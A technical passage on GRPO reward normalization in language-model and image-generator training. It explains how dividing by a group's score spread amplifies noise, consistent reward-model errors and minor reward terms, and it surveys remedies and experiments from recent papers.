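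One correction, used in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to sample more responses for prompts that have a larger influence on performance on the target data, and fewer for prompts whose groups repeatedly have equal scores. Another is to multiply each prompt's update by its intended share of training divided by its probability of selection, as IS-GRPO does. This weighting restores the original average only if every prompt keeps some chance of selection, and the large weights on rarely selected prompts make the update noisier.

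## When small score differences are mostly noise

GRPO gives a group whose scores differ only because of noise as much weight as a group whose scores reflect real differences in quality. Random noise mostly slows learning. A small but consistent error in the reward model is more dangerous, because dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ, enlarges it when the responses are otherwise about equally good.

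### Quality plus noise

Suppose each score is the response's quality, in the reward model's units, plus an error:

score = quality + noise.

If the two are independent, their variances add up:

σ² = σ_q² + σ_n²,

where σ_q² is the variance of quality among the policy's responses to the prompt and σ_n² is the variance of the noise. The ratio σ_q/σ_n is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. At an SNR of 1, half of the score variance is noise.

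Suppose an AI judge gave prompt B's scores of 5.02, 5.01, 4.99 and 4.98, and scoring the same response again typically moves its score by 0.02. Noise alone would then give four equally good responses an average variance of 0.0004 (with divisor G − 1). B's variance is 0.00033, so its scores are no evidence that the responses differ. GRPO still gives them advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If the responses are equally good, the top one has a one in four chance of coming first again if they are all rescored. The same noise would make up less than 0.1% of prompt A's variance.

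An error that adds the same amount to every score in a group does no harm, because centring removes it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested something similar with an automatic checker. They trained models to write short programs, rewarded them by the share of unit tests passed, and reversed 10 percent of the test results. When the errors affected all eight responses in a group alike, Qwen3-8B finished training with a score of 0.881 to 0.883 on held-out problems, compared with 0.884 without errors. When the errors affected each response separately, it scored 0.852 to 0.863. A second model showed the same pattern, though most settings had only one or two runs.

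Silent groups may explain part of this difference. If all eight responses in a group are correct, reversing every result leaves the scores equal, so the group stays silent. But if each result independently has a 10 percent chance of being reversed, at least one response is marked wrong in 57 percent of such groups. When exactly one is marked wrong, GRPO gives that correct response an advantage of −2.65.

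*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) works out how often noise reverses the sign of an advantage. With normally distributed noise, a response whose quality lies a distance d from the group's mean quality gets the correct sign with probability

Φ( d / (σ_n √(1 − 1/G)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to groups of eight. Its third column follows from the earlier formula for GRPO's update, if the noise is unrelated to the gradients.

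| SNR | Noise share of score variance | Average update, relative to no noise | Correct sign, response one σ_q from the mean | Correct sign, response half a σ_q from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 89% | 98% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 45% | 70% | 61% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 24% | 61% | 55% |

Most responses lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so the fourth column is optimistic for a typical response. Even at an SNR of 0.25, the average update points in the right direction, but it is about a quarter of its normal size and comes with a lot of random movement.

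*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same for right-or-wrong rewards from an unreliable checker. The average gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect responses is J/σ, where J is 1 minus the sum of the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates, and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards within the group. Learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero, and reverses when J is negative. Checker errors shrink the gap most on hard prompts. With both error rates at 10 percent, J is 0.8. At a success rate of 0.5, the gap falls from 2 to 1.6, but at a success rate of 0.05 it falls from 4.6 to 2.3, because about two thirds of the responses marked correct are wrong.

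All of this assumes the errors are random. A typical learned reward model gives the same response the same score every time, and its errors may follow a pattern, such as scoring longer answers slightly too high. Such errors don't average out over training steps.

### Measuring the noise before training

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a way to measure the SNR of an AI judge. They used it while training the Thomson models, which Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and journalistic work. The judge scores each of several responses to a fixed set of prompts several times. The variance among repeated scores of the same response, averaged over all responses, is the judge's own noise, σ_judge². The average variance within a group when each response has just one score, as in training, is σ_adv². It contains both signal and noise, so

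SNR² = (σ_adv² − σ_judge²)/σ_judge² = σ_adv²/σ_judge² − 1.

If σ_adv² is 0.05 and σ_judge² is 0.04, the SNR is 0.5, and four fifths of the score variance in training is noise. The estimate of SNR² can be negative when there is little or no signal. For prompt B alone, it would be 0.00033/0.0004 − 1, or −0.17. Pooling many prompts makes the estimate steadier. Using the variance of the responses' average scores instead would overstate the SNR, because averaging removes noise that is present in training.

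Chen and colleagues report that the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) predicted whether a reward would improve during training. They used it to reject judges, instructions and settings whose scores were mostly noise, but did not try to maximize it. A judge that always preferred longer answers would have a high SNR, so they checked separately whether score differences matched the opinions of subject experts. Expert review is too slow to repeat after every change to the judge, but measuring the SNR requires only more calls to the judge.

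*AgentOmnia* (2026), a report by Huawei Cloud on training language-model agents, compares a reward model's judgements with reference judgements in more detail. It uses five checks:

- accuracy on individual criteria, with simple and advanced criteria counted separately so that easy format checks can't hide failures on hard ones
- agreement on the ranking of responses within each group, measured by Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties
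- how often advantages have the wrong sign
- how far normalized advantages are from the correct ones
- how much the score of one response varies when the model scores it again.

The reward model must reach a minimum on every check, so a good average can't hide a serious weakness.

The repeat-scoring check is weak by itself. It equals 1 minus four times the variance of repeated scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge whose scores typically move by 0.02 would get 0.998, even if the responses it compares differ by less than that. The check on normalized advantages is much stricter. If the predicted and correct advantages both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, their mean squared difference is 2 − 2ρ, and the check gives 2ρ − 1. Under the noise model above, ρ is roughly σ_q/σ, so the result falls to zero once noise makes up three quarters of the variance.

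### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute over-optimization in image generators to the division by σ. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open model, with GRPO on 5,000 prompts and eight images per prompt. With UnifiedReward as the reward model, the scores kept rising while the images grew unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, another reward model, the images became badly oversaturated around step 160.

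Their explanation is that the reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by a very small σ turns trivial gaps into large advantages, which they call illusory. HPSv2 had the smaller spread in scores and failed earlier, which fits the explanation, though two reward models can differ in many other ways.

They support this with a formula in which the gradient's length is proportional to 1/σ. This proportionality doesn't hold in general, because the formula treats the centred scores as fixed while σ changes. The centred scores shrink along with σ, so the squared advantages of eight images still add up to 8.

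But noise accounts for a growing share of those squared advantages. In the table, the noise has an assumed standard deviation of 0.02 while quality differences get smaller.

| Standard deviation of quality | Squared advantages from quality | Squared advantages from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The 1/σ rule does hold for a consistent error of fixed size, and this may be what darkened the images. Suppose half the images in each group are darker and the reward model scores them 0.01 too high. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, the darker images lead by 0.1 in average advantage. If that standard deviation falls to 0.005, they lead by 1.4. As the generator's images become more alike in quality, darkness has more influence on which ones it learns from. Without dividing by σ, the lead would stay at 0.01.

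Pref-GRPO, the proposed remedy, uses a different model to compare every pair of images in a group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help partly because they spread over the range from 0 to 1. But the method then subtracts the mean win rate and divides by the standard deviation, which removes this benefit. If the comparisons are consistent, the win rates of eight images always have a standard deviation of 0.33, and the advantages are ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. Any improvement must therefore come from ranking the images better or from spacing their rewards evenly.

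One of their experiments separates these two effects by converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates, which changes the spacing between scores but keeps the order the same. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet the prompt's requirements. GenEval is an older benchmark of the same ability.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
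| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 |
| The same, with 10% of outcomes reversed | 67.92 | 70.12 |

Converting the scores to win rates produced only 0.70 points of the 5.84-point gain on UniGenBench and 0.85 points of the 3.25-point gain on GenEval. The rest came with the pairwise model, UnifiedReward-Think, which may simply be more accurate. The largest gains, about 12 points each, were in rendering text and logical reasoning, and they seem more likely to come from detecting errors in the images than from reducing noise.

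Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilizer, because the converted scores also greatly reduced the drift toward dark images. Spacing the scores evenly could reduce the drift by limiting the influence of a few extreme scores. It would not remove a consistent preference for dark images, since an image wins a comparison whether it leads by 0.01 or by 1.

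The method tolerated random errors well, as the last row of the table shows. Each win rate averages seven comparisons, so randomly reversing 10 percent of the comparisons adds noise that accounts for only about 16 percent of the variance in win rates.

### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies shrink the advantages in groups whose scores differ little, and others are meant to make the scores or their order more reliable. This table shows how each remedy would treat prompt B in a batch with prompt A, and how much scoring it requires for a group of eight.

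| Remedy | B's highest advantage | Scoring for eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 1.26 | 8 scores |
| Dividing by the batch deviation of centred scores | 0.025 | 8 scores |
| A floor of 0.1 under σ | 0.20 | 8 scores |
| Averaging 16 scores per response | up to 1.73 | 128 scores |
| Ranks from existing scores | 1.34 | 8 scores |
| Win rates from a pairwise model | up to 1.73 | 28 comparisons |
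| Reliability weighting (STAR-GRPO) | at most 1 | 16 scores |

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, instead of each group's own, gives noise of a given size the same effect in every group, and groups with real differences dominate the update. This adds no computation, but it shrinks small differences that are real and gives too much weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores are exaggerated. In the earlier experiments with checkers, neither deviation was consistently better. With a Bradley–Terry-style reward, where amplified noise should be a worse problem, removing the group division helped.

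The trainer can divide by the larger of σ and a fixed minimum. Prompt A's advantages stay the same as under GRPO, while prompt B's shrink in proportion to its spread. A sensible minimum would be several times the noise measured by repeated scoring. At five times the noise, a group with no real differences gets advantages about a fifth of their usual size. The minimum is in score units, so each new reward model needs a new one. STAR-GRPO uses such a minimum but also makes several other changes, so its results don't isolate the minimum's effect.

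Averaging k independent scores of the same response divides the noise variance by k, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to √k. Sixteen scores per response would reduce the standard deviation of the noise on B from 0.02 to 0.005.

Scoring a response repeatedly doesn't help if the reward model always gives it the same score, and it doesn't correct errors that a judge makes every time. Different kinds of evaluators are less likely to make the same error. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes three such evaluators that check the same attempt by an agent operating phone apps. Human reviewers decide the cases where the evaluators don't reach a consensus.

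Repeated scoring may also be a poor use of computing time if responses are quick to generate. Scoring twice as many responses once each reduces scoring noise as much as scoring the same responses twice, and it also reduces sampling noise. Repeated scoring makes more sense for long agent tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of computing time.

A rubric with several criteria can have a similar effect in one pass. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that averaging M equally weighted criteria divides their noise variance by M if their errors are independent. With unequal weights, M becomes the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Five criteria with weights of 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 therefore reduce noise only as much as about 2.8 equally weighted ones. The paper offers this as a heuristic. A judge that misreads a response may well get several criteria wrong at once,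 in which case the errors are not independent.

### What ranking discards

*From Absolute to Relative* applies ranking to language models. Its method, RLRR, gives the best response in a group a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0, with the others evenly spaced in between. On a writing benchmark, replacing one reward model's scores with ranks from the same model raised Qwen3-1.7B's result from 72.88 to 73.64. The same change with a second reward model raised it from 73.12 to 74.71.

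Only the spacing between the responses' scores can explain these gains, because GRPO already removes the scale of the scores. The paper instead attributes the problem with scores to their unlimited range. The gains are about as small as the gain from converting UnifiedReward's scores.

A much higher result, 81.33, came from a new reward model that reads four responses together and ranks them. As in Pref-GRPO, both the judge and the method changed. Reading the responses together could itself make the ranking more reliable, because the judge applies the same standard to all of them. When the judge scores two responses in separate calls, the difference between the scores contains the noise of both.

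Ranking four responses at a time takes less compute than comparing every pair. But a group of eight has to be split into two lists, and the best response in a weak list initially gets the same rank as the best in a strong one. RLRR then re-ranks the whole group by correctness and length, which doesn't fully solve the problem for open-ended writing.

Ranks lose information when some differences in a group are real and others are not. Suppose one response is excellent and three are about equally poor:

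| Score | GRPO advantage from scores | GRPO advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| −1 | −0.56 | 0.45 |
| −1.02 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| −1.04 | −0.59 | −1.34 |

Computing advantages from scores reinforces only the excellent response and penalizes the poor ones almost equally. Computing them from ranks also reinforces the second response, although it is poor, and turns a score difference of 0.04 between the second and last responses into an advantage gap of 1.79. If the noise in the scores is 0.02, ranking amplifies it considerably in this group, whereas dividing by the group's standard deviation kept its effect small because the excellent response made σ large.

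Allowing ties would fix this example. If the three poor responses share a rank, each gets an advantage of −0.58 and the other response gets 1.73. In a group like B, every advantage becomes zero. When Chen and colleagues selected pairs of responses for an earlier training stage, they similarly dropped pairs whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10, because the judge's variability made the preference ambiguous.

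### Weighting scores by their reliability

*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets consistent errors. The method scores every response in two ways and treats an unusually high training score as suspicious if the second score doesn't support it. Each response gets a weight w between 0 and 1, which stays at 1 until the gap between the two scores passes a threshold, then falls exponentially.

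STAR-GRPO applies the weights before it calculates advantages. Suppose four responses have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the 10 is an error with a weight of 0.1. Plain GRPO gives advantages of −0.58 to the first three and 1.73 to the last. Multiplying by the weights afterwards reduces the last advantage to 0.17 but leaves the undeserved penalties on the other three. STAR-GRPO limits the last advantage to 0.1 and the penalties to about 0.03 each, because the suspicious score also counts for less in the group's baseline.

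A further factor reduces all of a group's advantages when all its scores are doubtful. Without this factor, giving every response a weight of 0.1 would have the same effect as giving every response a weight of 1, because a weighted average depends only on the relative sizes of the weights.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on medical questions. An AI judge with a rubric supplied the reward, and a judge without a rubric supplied the second score. The average score from a third judge, not used in training, rose from 0.271 to 0.317, and the gap between the training reward and that score narrowed from 0.294 to 0.232. The rate of overclaiming fell only from 24.6 to 22.0 percent.

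The method requires twice as many scores and depends on the two scorers making different mistakes. Tian and colleagues prove that if an error raises both scores by the same amount, no test based on their disagreement can detect it. Random noise in either score also creates disagreement, so a very noisy second scorer would cause the method to treat good responses as unreliable.

### Removing noise compared with changing the divisor

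The recommender study by Li and colleagues shows how much noise can harm training even when the average update stays the same. Its rewards come from matching titles, not from a reward model. In the usual procedure, each training example rewards a list only for the titles that one Reddit user named. On the film data, the random choice of user accounted for 85 percent of the variance of the advantages. This variance reflects users' different tastes rather than scoring errors, but it affects training in the same way as score noise. Using only one user's titles also left 55 percent of comparisons between lists without any signal, compared with 12 percent when all users' titles counted.

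Li and colleagues varied the reward and the divisor separately. These are the percentages of users' titles that appeared in the model's top 20, for a model with 2 billion parameters and with every request equally likely to be drawn:

| Reward for a title | Group deviation | Batch deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one randomly drawn user named it | 21.13 | 20.93 |
| The share of all users who named it | 22.53 | 21.95 |
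| 1 if any user named it | 22.53 | 21.84 |

Using all the answers gained 0.9 to 1.4 points with either divisor. Dividing by the group deviation always scored higher than dividing by the batch deviation, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, so the batch deviation did not make up for the noise. This is unsurprising with rewards of 0 and 1, because σ can't be tiny in a group whose rewards differ. The batch deviation might do better with reward-model scores, which can be arbitrarily close together.

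These new rewards also change the policy's objective. A cleaner test kept the original objective by calculating a separate advantage for every user and averaging these advantages for each list. This removes only the noise from drawing one user and leaves the expected update the same. It gained 0.93 points over three runs.

The noise mostly slowed training. Li and colleagues trained models with the usual procedure and with their own version, which rewards titles that any user named, until neither improved further. The difference at this model size shrank to 0.14 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The usual, noisier procedure took 43 GPU-hours to reach its best result, and their version took 30.

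## When the reward is a sum of several parts

Developers often add other terms to a reward model's score, such as a length penalty, a formatting bonus or a deduction for unsafe content. A term's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much its values vary among the responses to a prompt. If the reward model's score hardly varies within a group, GRPO can train the policy almost entirely on a term that developers intended to be minor.

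### Variance as a hidden weight

Suppose the total reward is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the developers chose. Let σ₁, σ₂ and σ_R be the within-group standard deviations of the two parts and the total, and let z₁ and z₂ be the parts after centring and division by their own standard deviations. GRPO's advantage is then

(R − mean of R)/σ_R = (w₁σ₁/σ_R) × z₁ + (w₂σ₂/σ_R) × z₂.

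The effective weight of the first part is therefore w₁σ₁/σ_R. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same result for any number of parts.

The covariance between the parts matters too. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how strongly each part correlates with the advantage. With weights included, the correlation for the first part is

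(w₁σ₁² + w₂Cov(r₁, r₂)) / (σ₁σ_R).

If the covariance is negative enough, this correlation is negative too, and the update favours responses that do worse on that part.

Suppose a developer adds a 0.2 bonus for correct formatting to the scores on prompts A and B, and only the second-best and worst responses to each prompt receive it.

| Prompt | Total rewards | GRPO advantages | Effective weight of the score | Effective weight of formatting |
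|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1.2, 0, −0.8 | 1.30, 0.56, −0.56, −1.30 | 1.04 | 0.09 |
| B | 5.02, 5.21, 4.99, 5.18 | −0.83, 1.14, −1.14, 0.83 | 0.16 | 1.04 |

On A, the reward model's score still determines the order. The well-formatted responses have lower scores on average, and because of this covariance, formatting has a correlation of −0.37 with the advantage, so this group slightly discourages good formatting. On B, both well-formatted responses get positive advantages, and the response with the highest reward-model score gets an advantage of −0.83.

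Subtracting the mean without dividing by σ_R leaves these proportions unchanged within each group but greatly reduces B's influence on the batch, because B's largest advantage is then 0.11 and A's is 1.4.

The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads documents, describes a run in which this hidden weight did harm. Within ten steps, the formatting term contributed the most to the ranking of responses. The table term's contribution fell by half, and table scores got worse.

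Multiplying scores doesn't avoid the problem. Tan and colleagues multiplied a checker's 0/1 reward by an AI judge's grade for the reasoning, and accuracy on Olympiad problems peaked at 46.7 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for the checker alone. They attribute the small gain to groups with both right and wrong answers, where the gap in correctness far outweighs the differences in reasoning.

### Normalizing each part first

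MO-GRPO centres each part and divides it by its own standard deviation before adding the parts. If the K parts are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, however widely its raw scores vary.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO taught a Llama model to answer in English when it should have written Japanese. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability, since it contained no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model. These are the win rates:

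| Model and target language | GRPO | Centring alone | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Two simpler repairs also worked. When the readability reward included a large penalty for writing in the wrong language, Llama's win rate in Chinese was 71.5 percent with GRPO and 74.0 percent with MO-GRPO. Dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured on older data, prevented the failure in Japanese. Putting the rewards on a sensible common scale therefore seems to matter more than recalculating that scale for every group, although a fixed scale can become unsuitable when the type of text changes.

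The only experiment with a general-purpose reward model is harder to interpret. It combined the model's score with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for conflicting goals, but a policy that learned nothing would have scored nearly the same.

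Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalize each part within the group, then normalize the summed advantages over the whole batch. They point out that adding the rewards before normalizing them discards information. Suppose a group has two responses, and each response receives two rewards of 0 or 1. With the sample standard deviation, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 whether it scores higher on one reward or on both. GDPO gives it 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, before normalizing over the batch.

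They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the policy never learned the format. When all the responses in a group are equally correct, GRPO scales the format differences up to full size, and the policy may have needed that larger signal to learn the format. Amplifying a small term can therefore be useful.

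Normalizing first also makes it easier to adjust one weight without disturbing the others. Girgis and colleagues raise the weight of a safety penalty automatically whenever the policy breaks a rule too often. If they add the parts before normalizing, raising that weight also changes σ_R, which changes the effective weight of every other part. Normalizing first led to steadier weights and better compliance in a grid world, a driving simulation and a mathematics task.

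Changing a reward's weight doesn't always have much effect. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with an added reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit, because that reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a larger effect. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Before this training, the model scored 55.4 percent on AIME.

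### The cost of equal influence

Normalizing each part separately amplifies any part that barely varies. If seven of eight responses are well formatted, the eighth gets a normalized format score of −2.65, even if the policy learned to format reliably much earlier in training. Small differences that are mostly score noise are amplified just as much.

In one test of MO-GRPO, a simple choice among 50 options, the reward with the largest variance was also the noisiest, so reducing its influence was bound to help. Equalizing the parts' influence would do harm if the part with the smallest variance were the noisiest.

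The developers of OCRia-1 tried normalizing each part, but it "did not work for our reward". They instead cut a part's weight by up to 70 percent as responses stop differing on it, unless the model is stuck on that part. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) similarly adds a factor to GDPO that reduces the weight of rewards the policy has mastered.

*DVAO* (2026) multiplies the weight of each normalized part by that part's standard deviation, so parts with little variance count less. This mostly undoes the normalization. The standard deviation in the weight cancels the one in the divisor, which leaves

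(R − mean of R) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂ + …).

Within a group, the parts have the same relative influence as in GRPO, and only the common divisor differs.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents to care for simulated dementia patients, and replace each part of the reward with centred ranks from −1 to 1. They object that under GRPO, when most responses tie, a single higher-scoring response gives all the others a negative advantage. Ranks reduce this effect but can't remove it, because the ranks in a group must sum to zero. With scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, each tied response gets an advantage of −0.58 under GRPO and −0.33 with ranks.

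### When the coefficient cancels

The hidden weight is most extreme when the main reward doesn't vary at all. Suppose every response in a group fails the task and gets the same main reward C, plus a small extra term λs:

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ.

The group mean is C + λ × (mean of s), and the standard deviation is λσ_s. GRPO's advantage is therefore

λ(sᵢ − mean of s)/(λσ_s) = (sᵢ − mean of s)/σ_s.

The coefficient λ cancels, so values of 0.1 and 0.001 give the same advantages unless λσ_s is small enough for the constant ε in the denominator to matter.

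In a mixed group, the same term can be negligible. Suppose success earns 10, λ is 0.1 and σ_s is 0.3. If half the responses succeed, σ_R is about 5, so the term's effective weight is 0.03/5, or 0.006. If all the responses fail or all succeed, its effective weight is 1.

On hard prompts, most groups contain only failures. A plain 0/1 reward would give no training signal from those groups, but if the reward includes an extra term, they train the policy on that term at full strength.

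The coefficient λ keeps its effect if the trainer subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, or divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It also keeps its effect if the trainer normalizes each term separately and then applies λ, but the term λ multiplies then has the same influence however little it varies.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the divisor used in GRPO. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the covariances between its parts, and *CorrGRPO* replaces those covariances with correlations. If only one part varies, the divisor is 1, so a small part stays small. Compared with GRPO, this raised average coding accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points across four model sizes.

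### The Dark Room experiments

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage a small extra reward can do. Wang trains agents based on Qwen3 models in 74 preregistered arms, or training runs with different settings. Most arms use ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with at most 50 steps, where success earns a reward of 10.

At each step, the agent also predicted some features of what it would observe next, such as its location. The extra reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole attempt, these extra rewards add up to at most 0.1, which is small compared with 10.

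All eleven runs that kept this reward and GRPO's usual division throughout collapsed. On ALFWorld, prediction accuracy reached 100 percent, success fell to about zero, and attempts ran to the step limit. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

The training software normalized up to 200 individual steps together rather than four whole attempts, so advantages could be as large as about 14. In groups with only failures, advantages reached 5 to 9. Wang tried λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend across λ values, and the final success rate never exceeded 1 percent.

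These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

| Prediction reward | Normalization | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| None | GRPO | 49.5% |
| Yes | GRPO | 1.0% |
| Yes | Centring alone | 51.6% |
| None | Centring alone | 52.6% |
| Yes | GRPO, dropping groups with only failures | 39.6% |
| Yes | Each part separately, as in GDPO | 31.2% |
| Random values with the same variance | GRPO | 23.4% |

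Each figure comes from one run and averages its last six evaluations, so gaps of a few points mean little. Removing the division returned success to the baseline level, but the prediction reward brought no benefit. Separate normalization avoided the collapse but did worse than the baseline. In a larger evaluation of 140 games, its two runs scored 27.9 and 32.1 percent, compared with 42.9 and 40.7 percent for the matching baselines.

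The random values did harm but didn't drive success to zero, because the policy can't learn to increase them. The baseline never collapsed, although it also included a small penalty for invalid actions, which GRPO would amplify in the same way. Amplification therefore seems most dangerous when the policy can keep raising the extra term while doing worse at the task.

RLOO and REINFORCE++, which don't divide by the group's standard deviation, also avoided the collapse with the same prediction reward. These were single runs, but they fit the explanation.

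Wang also developed a rule that warns of collapse when the randomness of the policy's output has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 95 percent and attempts last at least 95 percent of the step limit. Wang set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, and the rule then caught three held-out collapses 13, 53 and 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Three collapses are a small sample, and a different extra reward would need different warning signs.

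Early warning matters because Wang found no way to restore a collapsed policy. Removing the division 70 steps after one collapse left success at zero. Removing the prediction reward early in training, before performance started to fall, prevented the collapse.

### Phantom advantages and the choice of filter

DAPO drops groups whose responses all get the same reward, which should remove the groups where the coefficient cancels. This works only if the filter compares task outcomes. If it compares total rewards, small differences in the extra term make these groups appear informative.

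Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, calls the resulting advantages phantom advantages. Yu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with five responses per problem and the reward

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λ × min(length/512, 1).

With λ = 0.3, these were the accuracies after 40 steps, from a starting accuracy of about 0.715:

| Groups removed from the update | GRPO | Centring alone |
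|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | 0.718 |
| Groups with equal total rewards | 0.040 | 0.747 |
| Groups with equal outcomes | 0.754 | 0.738 |

The GRPO column shows averages over four runs, and the other column shows single runs. In the two collapsed settings, final responses were about 3 to 18 tokens long. While training was still healthy, the filter on total rewards removed about 2 of 32 groups per batch, and the filter on outcomes removed 16 to 24.

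The same thing happened in DAPO's official training code, in one run per setting. When the filter used the total reward, accuracy fell to 0.160, and the trainer never needed extra responses to refill a batch. When the filter used accuracy instead, accuracy rose to 0.763, and 29 of 40 steps needed extra responses. DAPO's published version filters on accuracy, so the risk comes from changing that setting.

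Single runs on harder mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. GRPO fell to zero both without a filter and with a filter on total rewards, but reached 0.647 with a filter on outcomes. Centring alone reached between 0.639 and 0.675 across the three settings.

Yu attributes the collapse to groups with only wrong answers, where the shortest wrong answer gets the highest advantage. Groups with only correct answers probably also contributed. The model initially solved over 70 percent of the problems, so many of the groups that the outcome filter removed must have been all correct. In such groups, GRPO amplifies the preference for the shortest correct answer, which can gradually eliminate the reasoning.

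*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and gave correct answers a bonus for being short. In one of two runs, accuracy stayed at 84.4 percent while responses became 59 percent shorter. In the other, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 59.6 percent, even though the reward for wrong answers had no length term.

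Three further runs added a length term for wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and all three collapsed. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapses to growing pressure towards short wrong answers, but their formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward. All five runs included a bonus for short correct answers, which may be the common cause.

Two of Yu's probes, each run once per filter setting, didn't collapse. One reversed the length term to favour the longest wrong answer, and accuracy ended between 0.736 and 0.754. The other penalized wrong answers that lacked the expected answer marker, and accuracy ended between 0.736 and 0.769. Making an answer longer or adding a marker leaves the reasoning in place, while cutting the answer short removes it. The runs lasted only forty steps, so these terms could still do harm later.

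### Adding terms to a reward model's score

Most of these experiments used automatic checkers or task rewards, so applying their results to a learned reward model is largely inference. Reward-model scores almost never tie, and the coefficient rarely cancels completely. But an extra term can still dominate the combined reward when its weighted spread, λσ_s, exceeds the spread of the reward model's scores, as the formatting bonus does on prompt B.

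The policy's responses could gradually become more alike in quality during training. The reward model's scores would then move closer together, which would raise the effective weight of a length penalty even if the penalty itself stayed the same.

How much this matters depends on the term. If B's responses really are equally good, it's reasonable to learn formatting from them. A length penalty is riskier because the policy can keep shortening its responses after the unnecessary text is gone. Dividing the centred scores by their standard deviation across the batch would limit the risk. In a batch of A and B with the formatting bonus, B's largest advantage would fall from 1.14 to 0.14.

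If the trainer subtracts a KL penalty from the score before normalizing, the penalty is also part of the sum. A penalty with a standard deviation of 0.2 within a group varies 18 percent as much as A's scores but 13 times as much as B's.

The filter should probably use only the reward model's score. If a developer drops groups with a standard deviation below 0.05, prompt B is kept when the filter uses the total reward (standard deviation 0.096) but dropped when it uses the reward model's score (0.016). Dropping B also discards what the model could learn from it about formatting, so filtering on the reward model's score makes most sense when the other reward terms can damage quality.

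A large spread in the reward model's scores can outweigh a safety penalty. Suppose four responses score 4, 1, 0 and −1, and the highest-scoring one is unsafe. A penalty of 2 lowers its reward to 2, but it still ranks first and gets an advantage of 1.34, so training makes the unsafe response more likely.

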